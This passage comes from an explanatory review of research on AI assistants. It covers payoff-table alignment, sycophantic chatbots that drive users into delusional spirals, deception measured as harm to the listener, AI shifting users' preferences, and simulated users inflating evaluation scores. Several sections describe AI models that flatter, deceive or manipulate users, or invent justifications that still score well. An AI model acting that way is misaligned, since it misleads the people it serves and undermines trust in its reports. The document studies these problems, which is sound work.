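The assistant's "welfare" is a list of things the developers want. The training checks that the two sides' payoffs differ and that the model draws the right conclusion from its own payoff table, but not that the payoffs are accurate. A model could therefore invent a table that justifies whatever it was going to do and still score well.

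Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on mathematics, writing, ambiguous questions and safety. On average, the combined score was 7.2% higher than with the best of the other rewards they tried. The trained model asked for clarification or covered several meanings on 94% of ambiguous questions, up from 4% before training. It also gave helpful answers to 92% of the clear questions, so it didn't learn to ask every time.

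The model trained on the user's score alone, however, was better for users on three of the four tasks, by the paper's own measure.

| Task | $U$ after training on $U$ alone | $U$ after training on $\sqrt{U\times R}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.378 | 0.417 |
| Writing | 0.472 | 0.465 |
| Ambiguous questions | 0.735 | 0.656 |
| Safety | 0.751 | 0.622 |

GTAlign's answers scored higher for quality on all four tasks, so its lower $U$ presumably comes from length and delay. Whether users are better off depends on how much they mind waiting, and the weights in $U$ are assumptions about this.

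In a small study, three people rated GTAlign's replies 4.15 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.73 for a version trained only to imitate good examples and 3.46 for the original model. The study didn't include the model trained on $U$ alone. The raters judged finished replies, so the study also didn't test whether clarifying questions lead people to give more detail, the move the game depends on.

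The payoff table also lets a provider change the assistant's behaviour without retraining. Zhu and colleagues stop the model after it writes the table, change the numbers, and let it continue. In their example, customers switch from a flat subscription to paying per token, so the researchers subtract the cost of tokens from the user's payoffs. The assistant then answers directly instead of asking for clarification.

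The paper acknowledges that a provider could use the same method to favour itself. It argues that an explicit table is easier to audit than a bias hidden in the weights, and that the provider's reward falls to zero if the user gets nothing. But outsiders can audit the table only if the company lets them see it, and the reward protects users only from the worst outcomes, since $U=0.2$ and $R=0.8$ earn the same reward as 0.4 each. The method also weakens the argument that fixed weights commit a provider to a rule, because the provider changes the rule halfway through a reply without changing the weights.

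## Conversations that change the user's beliefs and preferences

So far the user's goal $\theta$ has mostly stayed fixed, and nothing the assistant said has changed it. These are strong assumptions for a long conversation. Suppose a teacher who is thinking of leaving her job to open a café talks to a chatbot about it every evening for months. By the end she may be far more confident that the café would make money, and may care less about a steady salary. Her beliefs and preferences affect what she says next, so they belong in the state, and the chatbot's messages help change them.

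An MDP can include such a state without any new mathematics. An assistant that maximises $R$ will then move her beliefs and preferences to wherever $R$ is highest, just as it would any other part of the state. It is harder to decide whether the change was good for her, because we can compare her beliefs with the facts about the café but may have no similar standard for her preferences.

### One round with a sycophantic chatbot

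In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) model a user whose beliefs change in conversation with a sycophantic chatbot, one that tends to agree with whatever the user says. They wanted to explain cases in which long conversations left people highly confident of outlandish beliefs. One accountant, for example, started using a chatbot for office tasks and within weeks believed he was trapped in a false universe.

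Each round of their model has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion, drawn at random from her current beliefs. If the teacher thinks a profit has probability 0.6, she says six times in ten that the café would make money.
2. The chatbot privately collects $k$ facts that bear on the question, such as a similar café's takings and the number of people who walk past the site.
3. The chatbot chooses a reply. An impartial reply reports one of the facts, picked at random. A sycophantic reply makes whichever claim about these facts, true or false, would most strengthen the opinion she has just stated.
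4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, and the next round begins.

The sycophancy rate $\eta$ is the probability that a reply is sycophantic. (Chandra and colleagues call it $\pi$, but this report uses $\pi$ for a policy.) If the user changes her mind, the chatbot supports her new opinion, so it isn't trying to persuade her of anything in particular.

A user updates her beliefs from a chatbot's replies in the same way that an assistant updates its beliefs about a user's goal from the user's messages. How much a reply changes her beliefs depends on how she thinks the chatbot chooses its replies. A naive user assumes that the chatbot is always impartial.

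In the simulations there are two facts per round, the user starts at 0.5, and each fact points to the truth with probability 3/5 and away from it with probability 2/5. Suppose that the café would in fact lose money. The teacher says that it would do well, and the chatbot mentions something favourable. If she is naive, her belief in a profit becomes

$$\frac{0.5\times0.6}{0.5\times0.6+0.5\times0.4}=0.6.$$

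She is now more likely to say the café would succeed, so a sycophantic chatbot is more likely to give her another favourable claim. That claim would raise the probability she assigns to success to 0.69. Each favourable claim multiplies her odds by 1.5, and each unfavourable one divides them by 1.5.

Chandra and colleagues define a catastrophic delusional spiral as reaching at least $1-\varepsilon$ confidence in the false claim within $T$ rounds. They set $\varepsilon$ to 1% and $T$ to 100. The teacher reaches 99% confidence once she has heard 12 more favourable claims than unfavourable ones.

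### How often the user ends up deluded

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations at each sycophancy rate from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1. With a naive user, even a chatbot with a rate of 0.1 caused significantly more spirals than an impartial one. At a rate of 1, half of the conversations ended in a spiral, because the replies contained no information about the world and were as likely to convince the user of the falsehood as of the truth.

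They also tested a chatbot that made up claims at random, regardless of the user's opinion. At every rate above zero, it caused fewer spirals among naive users than a sycophantic chatbot did, so agreeing with the user does harm beyond that of the false claims.

Next they restricted the sycophantic chatbot to true facts but let it choose which one to mention. Spirals became less common but still increased with the sycophancy rate. We can calculate the size of this effect for a naive user because each reply moves her belief one step up or down. The table gives the probability that she ever becomes 99% sure of the falsehood, so the rates within 100 rounds are somewhat lower.

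| Chatbot | $\eta=0$ | $\eta=0.5$ | $\eta=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can make false claims | 0.8% | 31% | 50% |
| States only truths | 0.8% | 6% | 15% |

If the teacher says the café would make money, the truthful sycophant can support her unless both facts are unfavourable, so she hears a favourable fact with probability $1-0.6^2=0.64$, compared with 0.4 from an impartial chatbot. Once she is more than about 71% sure of a profit, an always sycophantic chatbot gives her more favourable facts than unfavourable ones, even though most of the facts it collects are unfavourable.

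An informed user knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic. She starts by treating every sycophancy rate as equally likely, and learns about the rate and the café together. Suppose she says that the café would make money, and a chatbot that can lie agrees. A sycophantic reply would always agree, while an impartial one would agree with probability 0.6 if the café would make money and 0.4 if it wouldn't. With an average sycophancy rate of 0.5, the probability of agreement is 0.8 if the café would make money and 0.7 if it wouldn't, so her belief rises only from 0.5 to 0.53. A disagreement could only come from an impartial reply, so it lowers her belief to 0.4, as much as it would if she knew the chatbot was impartial.

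Informed users spiralled much less often. With the chatbot that could lie, spirals were significantly more common than in the impartial baseline at sycophancy rates from 0.1 to 0.5, but they became less common at rates of 0.6 and above because such frequent agreement was easy to detect. With the truthful chatbot, spirals were more common than with the lying one, and they exceeded the baseline at sycophancy rates of 0.2 and above. Chandra and colleagues suspect that sycophancy is harder to detect when the chatbot selects true statements. Each agreement also changes the user's belief more, since even a sycophantic reply has to be true. In the example, one such reply would raise her belief to 0.58.

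However, these rates must be small. When the café would lose money, the evidence she hears multiplies her odds of a profit by a factor that averages 1, provided that her model of the chatbot is correct. Such a factor has at most a 1 in 99 chance of ever reaching 99, the value needed to move her from 50% to 99%. An informed user therefore spirals at most about 1% of the time, averaged over the sycophancy rates she considers possible, however long she talks.

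The large effects in this model come from users who reason perfectly but trust the chatbot too much. The title's claim about ideal reasoners also holds for informed users, but the danger to them is far smaller. Chandra and colleagues argue that even a slight increase in risk matters when a chatbot has hundreds of millions of users.

### What an ideal reasoner shows about people

The simulation shows that a spiral doesn't require foolish or wishful thinking. Chandra and colleagues chose its settings arbitrarily, so it can't show how common spirals are, though they report that other values gave the same pattern. Their estimate of a realistic sycophancy rate, 50% to 70%, comes from earlier tests of language models on medical and mathematical questions rather than from months of personal conversation.

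They also describe the ideal user as an upper limit on how well people could resist. That seems too strong, because real people have protections that the simulated user lacks. The teacher can ask a bank or a friend, and she may lose interest. But outside evidence may help less than expected once she is convinced. At that point, a chatbot that always agrees and can lie raises her belief by nearly one step each round, while one impartial fact from elsewhere lowers it by only 0.2 of a step on average.

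People may also update more slowly. In an experiment in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), participants revised their beliefs about an AI's accuracy in the right direction, but by only about half as much as Bayes' rule required. If the teacher's log-odds moved half as far with each claim, she would need 23 more favourable claims than unfavourable ones instead of 12. Slower updating would delay a spiral but might not prevent it, and someone slow to revise her view of the chatbot would also be slow to notice that it always agrees.

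*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) offers a similar theory and tests it with people. In its model, the chatbot draws its evidence as if the user's stated opinion were true. Suppose the teacher's belief in a profit is 0.6. She will hear favourable evidence with probability 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, which raises her belief to 0.69. Otherwise it falls to 0.5, so her belief after one round is still 0.6 on average. Over many rounds, users who start at 0.6 become increasingly certain, but the share who end up convinced of a profit is 60%, the same as their initial belief, so they learn nothing about the café.

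In the experiment, 557 people tried to discover the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6, which was that all three numbers are even. They made a guess in each of three rounds, and GPT-5.1 gave them a new sequence between rounds.

| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| At random, from sequences that obeyed the rule | 29.5% | −56.8 |
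| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Without instructions on how to choose | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The chatbot that fitted people's guesses resembles the truthful sycophant, because its sequences also had to obey the real rule. The results are clear for confidence but less so for discovery, where the difference between fitting and contradicting people's guesses could be due to chance. Random sequences did much better than the default chatbot, although more people dropped out of that group before giving a final rating. The task also took only about five minutes and had nothing to do with the participants' lives, so the results are weak evidence about beliefs people care about.

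Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, analyzed 391,562 messages in the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, and 15.5% of the users' messages showed delusional thinking. This fits the theory, but we can't tell from the study whether sycophancy caused the delusions, because everyone in the sample had reported harm and there was no comparison group of other users. Users can also continue to spiral after they come to suspect their chatbots of sycophancy, as happened in two well-known cases that Chandra and colleagues describe.

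### Deception as harm to the listener

A sycophant can mislead people without saying anything false. *Defining Deception in Decision Making* (Abdulhai, Caroll and colleagues, 2024) covers such cases because it defines deception by how a message affects the listener, rather than by whether each sentence is true.

In one model, the speaker faces a POMDP whose state contains the facts, the listener's beliefs about them, and the listener's idea of how the speaker chooses messages. After the speaker sends a message, the listener updates their beliefs and takes whichever action seems best for them. The speaker sees this action and receives its own reward, which may differ from the listener's.

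The speaker's deceptiveness is the regret it causes the listener,

$$\text{Regret}=\sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[r_L(s,a_L^t)\mid b_L^0\big]-\sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[r_L(s,a_L^t)\mid b_L^t\big],$$

where $r_L$ is the listener's reward, $a_L^t$ is the listener's action, $b_L^0$ is the belief before the conversation and $b_L^t$ is the belief after the messages so far. The speaker is deceptive if the regret is positive, altruistic if it is negative and neutral if it is zero. (The equation in the paper has the opposite sign, but this is how its text defines the terms.)

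Suppose that resigning is worth 10 to the teacher if the café makes money and −10 if it doesn't, while keeping her job is worth 0. The café would in fact lose money. She starts out believing it would make money with probability 0.45, so without the chatbot she would keep her job. One favourable claim from the chatbot raises that probability to 0.55, and she resigns. The regret is 10 whether or not the claim was true.

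The definition also classifies some honest advice as deceptive. If the café would lose money, an impartial chatbot would give the teacher a favourable fact 40% of the time, and the expected regret would be 4. If the café would make money, it would do so 60% of the time, and the expected regret would be −6. Weighted by her initial beliefs, the average is 0.55 × 4 − 0.45 × 6 = −0.5, so impartial advice is good for her on average. But the definition holds the facts fixed, and even usually reliable evidence can only hurt someone who would have made the right choice without it.

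Silence causes the opposite problem. If the teacher starts at 0.6 and the chatbot knows that the café would fail, its silence causes no regret, even though a convincing warning would have saved her 10. The user loss defined earlier counts those 10 because it compares the chatbot with the best possible chatbot instead of with no conversation.

The reward $r_L$ can measure the accuracy of the listener's beliefs as well as the results of their actions. To see which version matches people's judgements, Abdulhai and colleagues had 50 people rate the deceptiveness of 1,500 interactions in total. They correlated these ratings with each version of regret and with ratings from language models.

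| Scenario | Regret from actions | Regret from beliefs | Both combined | GPT-4's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selling a house | 0.34 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.19 |
| Advice from a nutritionist | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| Small talk between colleagues | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.19 |

People's ratings correlated more strongly with the effect on beliefs than with the effect on actions. The combined measure had the strongest correlation, but Abdulhai and colleagues used regression to learn how to combine the two effects, which gave it an advantage over language models that only rated the interactions. Even so, a correlation of 0.37 accounts for only about 14% of the variation in people's ratings of the nutritionist.

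In a follow-up, *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) argue that belief regret, as they now calculate it, measures how far beliefs move but not whether they become more accurate. Moving the teacher's belief from 0.45 to 0.60 would score the same as moving it to 0.30. They propose measuring how far the listener's beliefs are from the truth after each message, and report that this matches human judgements better than four earlier measures. In simulated dialogues where another language model played the listener, training with this kind of penalty reduced deception by 77.6% compared with other instruction-tuned models.

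### When the user's preferences change

Suppose the teacher tells the chatbot in January that she wants security, and asks it not to help her resign before the summer. In March she asks it to write her resignation letter. If she has only learned something new about the café, we can judge her decision by the facts. But she may know no more than she did in January and now value independence more. The chatbot then has to decide which preference to serve, and its own messages may have caused the change.

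Williams and Young's equation for tracking goals already allowed the user's goal to change. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, ask which of the successive goals should count. They define a dynamic-reward MDP, or DR-MDP, as

$$\langle S,\Theta,A,T,\{R_\theta\}_{\theta\in\Theta}\rangle.$$

In a dynamic-reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP), $\theta$ is the person's cognitive state, which includes anything that affects how they evaluate an action. Each $\theta$ has its own reward function $R_\theta$. The transition function $T(s',\theta'\mid s,\theta,a)$ describes how the assistant's action $a$ changes both the state of the world $s$ and the person's cognitive state. A DR-MDP is normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best under every $\theta$ that the person could reach.

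In the café conversation, suppose the chatbot can either just answer the teacher's questions or also encourage her to open the café. Encouragement makes her value independence from the next round on, while a plain answer lets her return to valuing security. She judges each kind of reply as follows:

| What she values | Plain answer | Answer with encouragement |
|---|---|---|
| Security | 2 | −3 |
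| Independence | 0 | 5 |

The problem is normatively ambiguous because the best policy is to always give plain answers if we judge by her wish for security, but to always encourage her if we judge by her wish for independence. This differs from the incomplete preferences discussed earlier, since she can rank the two replies at any one time.

### Whose evaluation counts

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. The table shows the best plan under each for a three-round conversation that begins when the teacher values security. The baseline is what would happen if the chatbot gave plain answers and didn't try to influence her.

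| Objective | Preferences that judge the conversation | Best plan |
|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | Those she has at the start | Plain answers |
| Real-time reward | Those she has in each round | Encourage every time |
| Final reward | Those she has at the end | Encourage every time |
| Natural shifts | Those she would have had without influence | Plain answers |
| Constrained real-time | Those she has in each round, but the chatbot may not alter how they develop | Plain answers |
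| Myopic | Those she has now, ignoring later rounds | Plain answers |
| Privileged | Those the designer considers correct | Depends on the designer |
| ParetoUD | All those she could come to have | Plain answers |

Real-time reward scores each round by the user's preferences during that round, which seems natural because she is the one experiencing it. Encouraging her every time gives −3 + 5 + 5 = 7, compared with 6 for plain answers. She dislikes the first encouraging message, but it changes her preferences so that she enjoys the next two.

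Final reward gives the chatbot an even stronger incentive to influence the user, because it can ignore her early objections. Even in a one-round conversation, encouragement scores 5 under the preferences it creates, while a plain answer scores 2. Carroll and colleagues compare this objective with the usual training on human ratings, because a reply may influence the person before they rate it.

Initial reward avoids this, but it can lock in preferences the person would have outgrown. If the teacher already values independence when the conversation begins, perhaps after a month of watching videos about cafés, the best plan is to encourage her every time. If she later values security again, the chatbot will try to change her back.

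Serving a user's initial preferences can also lead a chatbot to change them. Suppose a user wants above all to run a café, but running one would make her hate it. A chatbot that maximises reward under her initial preferences would push her to open the café and then keep her there, however unhappy she became. Carroll and colleagues use a poet in their version, which they adapted from an example by the philosopher Derek Parfit.

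Objectives that prevent influence can also rule out useful help. Suppose the numbers in the example stay the same, but the teacher's wish for security is an exaggerated fear of running out of money, and the encouragement helps her overcome it. She dislikes the first conversation but is later glad of it, as people sometimes are with therapy. Most of us would now want the chatbot to encourage her, but every objective that favored plain answers still favors them. The DR-MDP is the same in both cases, so we can't use it to determine which influence is legitimate.

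The privileged reward could be the preferences the user would have on reflection, with full information and a clear head. But nobody can observe these preferences, and the designer would have to decide what counts as proper reflection. Carroll and colleagues also doubt that each person has a single true reward function for reflection to reveal.

ParetoUD, which Carroll and colleagues propose, requires the assistant to do at least as well as the baseline according to every preference the person could come to have. Among the policies that meet this requirement, it chooses one that can't be improved according to one preference without getting worse according to another. In the example, any encouragement fails the requirement because it lowers the total for someone who values security. But suppose the chatbot could also offer to check the café's accounts, which is worth 3 if she values security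 and 1 if she values independence. Checking the accounts every time then meets the requirement, with totals of 9 and 3 compared with 6 and 0 for plain answers.

The test is strict because an action must be acceptable under every preference that the chatbot could create. A more persuasive chatbot can create more preferences, so it may be allowed to do less. The test also needs inaction as a baseline, but it isn't obvious what counts as inaction when a user has just asked the chatbot a question. Silence, a refusal and a plain answer could each affect the user differently.

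Shortening the chatbot's planning horizon doesn't solve the problem either. With real-time reward, encouragement beats plain answers once $-3+5(H-1)>2H$, where $H$ is the number of rounds. This first happens at three rounds, so a chatbot that plans for only one or two gives plain answers. But a chatbot with a short horizon can also miss later harm. If an exaggerated claim about cafés pleased her today but made her distrust the chatbot next week, only a chatbot that planned that far ahead would avoid it. Carroll and colleagues prove that when a lasting change of preferences gives a higher long-run average reward, real-time reward will favour making that change if the horizon is long enough.

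With $\theta$ in the state, someone still has to choose which preferences should count. Using $R_\theta(s,a)$ with the current $\theta$ as the reward in each round means choosing real-time reward. Rewards that depend on the whole history can represent the other objectives. Carroll and colleagues think help is possible despite the lack of a perfect objective, since people have no theory of how to help friends whose preferences change, but they manage to do it.

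### Testing assistants on changing preferences

*AcCoRD* tests something more modest, whether assistants can keep up with what a user wants during a task. It has 100 shopping scenarios and 100 travel scenarios, with a language model as the user. There are four kinds of preference. If the teacher were buying an espresso machine for her café, they might be:

- **Firm but unstated:** it must fit under a shelf, which she mentions only if asked.
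- **Flexible:** she would like a red one but would accept another colour, with lower satisfaction.
- **Unachievable:** she wants to pay less than any suitable machine costs, and raises her limit when the assistant explains this.
- **Triggered:** she wants a built-in grinder, but only realises this when the assistant mentions a machine that has one.

Only the last two involve a change during the task, and the scenario sets in advance the fallback for a preference that can't be achieved. Five language models played the assistant. The table gives the range of their average scores on the tasks they completed under the standard prompt, where a score of 1 means fully satisfied.

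| Preference | Shopping | Travel |
|---|---|---|
| Firm but unstated | 0.71–0.80 | 0.66–0.88 |
| Flexible | 0.87–0.93 | 0.78–0.95 |
| Unachievable | 0.61–0.82 | 0.42–0.61 |
| Triggered | 0.09–0.23 | 0.38–0.66 |

Scores for flexible preferences are high partly because the scoring gives some credit even when the assistant fails to satisfy them. *AcCoRD* describes triggered preferences as the hardest for every model in both areas, but this is true only for shopping. In travel, three of the five models did slightly or clearly better on triggered preferences than on unachievable ones. The shopping result is based on only about 35 triggered preferences.

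Satisfying everything at once was much harder, and even the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, did so in at most 29% of shopping tasks and 21% of travel tasks. The assistants may have talked to the users too little, since GPT-4.1 typically sent the shopper just one message. Prompting the models to consider at each step whether to consult the user didn't reliably help. With this prompt, Llama 3.1 completed only 22.5% of the travel tasks, down from 95.7%, because it asked too many questions and ran out of turns. All five models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

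The benchmark avoids the question of whose evaluation counts by fixing the full list of preferences in advance. In Carroll and colleagues' terms, this is a privileged reward. An assistant that never mentions grinders loses points for failing to satisfy a preference the teacher never formed. This makes sense if she would have been glad to learn about them, but the same scoring would reward a salesperson for making her want a more expensive machine. *AcCoRD* can't distinguish the two cases because it doesn't measure whether acquiring the new preference makes the user better off.

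## How well the models describe real conversations

Many of the assistants described so far learned from simulated users, and much of the evidence that they work also comes from simulated users. These results apply to real people only if the simulated users behave enough like them. Researchers can test this in several ways, and a simulated user can do well on one test and badly on another.

### Predicting, ranking and training

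In a prediction test, researchers give the model real conversation histories and check how well it predicts what the user said next. In a ranking test, they run several assistants against the model and check whether it ranks them as real users do. In a training test, they train an assistant against the model and check whether it helps real users. In a test of this kind, 21 callers tried the policy that NJFun had learned.

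A model that was exactly right about users' behaviour and about $U$ would pass all of these tests, but an approximate model may fail some of them and still rank actions correctly. In the table-deletion example, nine in ten users answer a clarifying question, so asking is worth 8 and guessing 7. A model in which everyone answers would predict users' behaviour wrongly and give asking a value of 9 and guessing 7, but it would still correctly rank asking above guessing.

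Now let the assistant ask a second question, about which program the user has, so that it can give better instructions worth 12 instead of 10. Under the model, asking both questions is worth 12 − 2 = 10, and an assistant trained on it will ask both. If only seven in ten real users answer the second question, asking both is really worth

$$0.9\times0.7\times12-1-0.9=5.66,$$

which is worse than guessing at once. So a model that ranks existing assistants correctly can still train a bad one. Training searches for whichever policy has the highest value under the model, and it tends to find policies whose value the model overestimates.

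Accurate predictions don't guarantee good training either, because researchers measure accuracy on conversations with an existing assistant. If that assistant always explained documents and never asked a clarifying question, the logs contain no replies to one. A model could predict every logged message and still be wrong about how users respond when an assistant asks. *A survey of statistical user simulation techniques* (Schatzmann, Weilhammer and colleagues, 2006) makes this point about perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts a sequence. A model with low perplexity on old dialogues may not respond sensibly to a new strategy, and researchers build simulators mainly to try out new strategies.

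Ranking and training also depend on the user's utility $U$, which a model of the user's messages doesn't include. Each simulated conversation therefore has to be rated for how good it was, and often the simulator does this.

### From probability tables to language models

A user simulator is a program that generates messages from a user model $\pi_H$. It implements the assistant's transition function.

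The simplest early user model, which Eckert and colleagues proposed in 1997, predicted the user's next act from the system's last one. It represented acts by type, such as giving a destination, rather than by their wording. Schatzmann and colleagues give an example in which the simulated caller says they are flying from New York, then gives New York as their destination too. The model's state is too small to record the earlier answer, so the caller can't be consistent.

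Later simulators included more information in the state. Scheffler and Young gave the caller a fixed goal, but developers had to map out every path a dialogue could take. Pietquin made the probabilities depend on the caller's goal and on a memory of what the caller had already said, though he set those probabilities by hand. Georgila and colleagues learned the probabilities from data and described the dialogue in such detail that there were around $10^{87}$ possible states.

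Schatzmann and colleagues report that some of the better simulators of the time had a precision and recall of about 35%, compared with 20% for the simplest one. Precision is the share of the simulated user's acts that the real user also made at that point, and recall is the share of the real user's acts that the simulator reproduced. These figures understate the simulators' quality, because a user can often reply in several reasonable ways and the test counts only the reply the real user chose.

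In one experiment, researchers trained a dialogue strategy on each of three simulators, all built from the same data. Each strategy beat hand-written ones when tested on the simulator it was trained on, which was how researchers usually tested such strategies. But strategies trained on a poor simulator could fail on a better one.

Language models made user simulators much easier to build. A developer can describe a person and a goal in a prompt and have the model write that person's messages, or fine-tune a model on the user's side of real conversations. UserLM, for example, was trained on WildChat, a public collection of conversations between people and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

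### Simulated customers are easier to serve

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared simulated customers with people on τ-bench, a set of airline and retail tasks in which an agent can look up and change records. They recruited 451 participants to play the customers in 165 tasks, and had 31 simulators play the same customers. The agent was always GPT-5.2. Three separate groups of people did every task, so the study could also measure how much people differ from one another.

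The simulated customers were more talkative and polite than the people, and they seldom complained. The figures for GPT-4o are typical of the problem.

| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Switching to another approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Simulators also tended to give order numbers, names and dates all at once, where a person might just say they need help with a return.

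The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose simulators, in up to 77.8% of tasks, so an evaluation that uses them would usually overestimate the agent's success rate. The agent succeeded less often with the four simulators fine-tuned to imitate people than with actual people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the simulators' difficulty in following their role instructions, not to greater realism. For example, UserLM sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent.

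If the overestimate is larger for some agents than for others, which seems likely, it can change their ranking. Suppose one agent never asks for missing details, and succeeds with 80% of customers who give everything at once and 50% of those who don't. A second agent does ask, and succeeds with 76% and 70%. A simulator that always gives every detail favours the first agent. But if six in ten real customers leave something out, the first agent succeeds 62% of the time and the second about 72%. The study's main results concern a single agent, so they don't show how often such reversals happen. Zhou and colleagues recommend having people repeat a sample of the simulated tasks to check that the order of the agents stays the same.

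To summarise the comparison, they combine six scores into an index from 0 to 100. Four of these cover behaviour and use the formula

$$\text{Dice}=100\times\frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H},$$

where $M$ is the simulator's rate of some behaviour and $H$ is the human rate. For GPT-4o's expressions of uncertainty this gives $2\times7.3/21.9$, or 67. The other two scores cover the agent's success rate on tasks of similar difficulty and the ratings given after the conversation. One group of people compared with another scored 92.7 on the index, and the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0.

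The separate scores are more informative than the index. GPT-4o scored only 31.5 for communication style, but its average error on the agent's success rate was 0.096, the lowest of any simulator in the paper's main results and close to the 0.081 difference between groups of people. So a simulator can get the outcomes roughly right even when its messages don't sound like a customer's. The style is also not easy to correct with a better prompt. When Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to behave more like the people in their study, some habits improved, but its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6 in a trial of 50 tasks.

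### Who judges the conversation

The same study also compared participants' ratings of the agent with those from two substitutes. One, GPT-5.1, rated the agent much higher than people did on how human it seemed (by 55% of the scale), somewhat higher overall (by 18%), and slightly lower on whether it had completed the task.

The other substitute was τ-bench's automatic reward, which is 1 if the final records match the expected ones and 0 otherwise. People considered 70.6% of the conversations with a reward of 0 successful, and 33% of those with a reward of 1 unsuccessful or only partly successful. If both figures use the same definition of success, a reward of 1 did not predict a more satisfied customer.

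Later audits found faults in the benchmark that explain some of this disagreement. But some of it may come from a difference between $R$ and $U$, because the expected records follow the company's policies, and a customer may be delighted to receive a refund that the policy forbids. However, the participants were only playing customers and none gained or lost a refund, so their verdicts do not directly measure $U$ either.

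### Ordinary chats

Unlike customer service tasks, most conversations with chatbots don't come with detailed instructions. Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, therefore compared simulated conversations with about 1,000 real ones in 16 areas, including health, job applications, travel and poetry. Their method, realsim, uses a language model to summarise what each real user was trying to do. A simulator then attempts the same task with GPT-4o-mini as the assistant.

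Six of the seven simulators tested were general models that played either a generic person or a persona written for the task, such as someone newly diagnosed with diabetes. In the last two columns of the table, 0 means that the simulated users gave the same mix of feedback or personal information as the real users.

| Users | Words per conversation | Difference in feedback | Difference in personal information |
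|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 150 | | |
| UserLM | 90 | 6.7 | 22.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini, generic | 418 | 45.4 | 49.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini, persona | 524 | 45.3 | 77.7 |
| GPT-5.2, generic | 659 | 27.5 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5.2, persona | 2,102 | 27.3 | 91.5 |
| Gemma 3, generic | 309 | 27.6 | 57.9 |
| Gemma 3, persona | 412 | 25.4 | 89.0 |

The general models' simulated users praised the assistant far more than real users did and revealed much more about themselves. Both differences would make an assistant look better than it is, because it would rarely have to handle criticism or work out missing context. Adding a persona made the simulated users reveal even more, so a developer who adds a detailed life story for realism may be making the assistant's task easier.

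Simulated requests also differed from real ones. For job applications, real users mostly asked the chatbot to write or edit something, while GPT-4o-mini, simulating users, generated questions about how to improve a résumé. The evaluation therefore measures the wrong skill, although this doesn't bias it in a particular direction.

UserLM came closest to real users on most measures, although it had an advantage because some of the test conversations came from WildChat, which it was trained on. But in Zhou and colleagues' study, it scored 62.0 on the index, below most of the general models. Training on ordinary chats seems to have taught it how people chat but not how to play a customer with specific instructions. Some of the differences in the table may also come from the assistant, because the real users were talking to other, often older, models, and people respond differently to different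 answers.

### A good judge with unrealistic queries

Different tests of a search simulator can give very different results. Zerhoudi, Mitrovic and Granitzer (2026), in *AUTOSIM*, built a simulator that writes queries and judges whether the passages a search system finds are relevant. They compared its judgements with those of assessors at NIST, the US standards agency, on three yearly collections of search conversations.

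Kendall's $\tau$ measures agreement between two rankings as the share of pairs of systems they put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Twelve systems make 66 pairs. AutoSim's $\tau$ was 0.66 for 2023, which corresponds to agreement on about 55 pairs, and 0.91 for 2024 and 2025, or about 63 pairs. Agreement was lower for systems of similar quality. On the six closest systems in 2023, $\tau$ was 0.33, which could be chance.

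By default, though, the simulated messages were very different from real ones, averaging 37.5 words compared with 12.8 for real users. A simulator can still rank systems well with such messages because the ranking depends on its relevance judgements. Removing the simulated user's persona didn't reduce the agreement.

Simulated queries can inflate the estimate of how well a system serves people. Zerhoudi and colleagues ran searches with real and simulated queries and scored the results from 0 to 1, with higher scores when relevant passages appeared near the top. On the 2024 conversations, real users' queries scored 0.02 on average and the default simulator's scored 0.15. When a real query found nothing relevant, the simulated one still found something relevant 57% of the time. A company that required a score of 0.05 before release would have released this system if it had tested only with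 the simulator. On an easier set of conversations from 2023, the simulator showed no clear bias.

When prompted to write short queries, the simulator still overestimated the score by 0.087. After fine-tuning on the real messages, it overestimated the score by 0.014, too little to distinguish from zero. Even with the best prompts tested, a trained classifier could tell simulated messages from real ones most of the time, but it did no better than guessing once the simulator was fine-tuned.

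Three people also read whole conversations and tried to pick out the real user. Each spotted the default simulator in at least 28 of 30 trials, but the fine-tuned one in only 4 to 11. Guessing would give about 15, so at least one reader, who scored 4, could see a difference and thought the simulator seemed more human. This contradicts Zerhoudi and colleagues' conclusion that people couldn't tell the fine-tuned simulator from a real user. The organisers of the collections wrote the "real" messages, so these may differ from what people type into a search system.

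### What a simulator teaches an assistant

Until recently, there was little direct evidence about which user simulators produce better assistants. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a small assistant, Qwen2.5-3B, against different simulators, keeping everything else the same, including the language models that scored the conversations. Some simulators were prompted to play a user, and one was fine-tuned on users' messages from WildChat.

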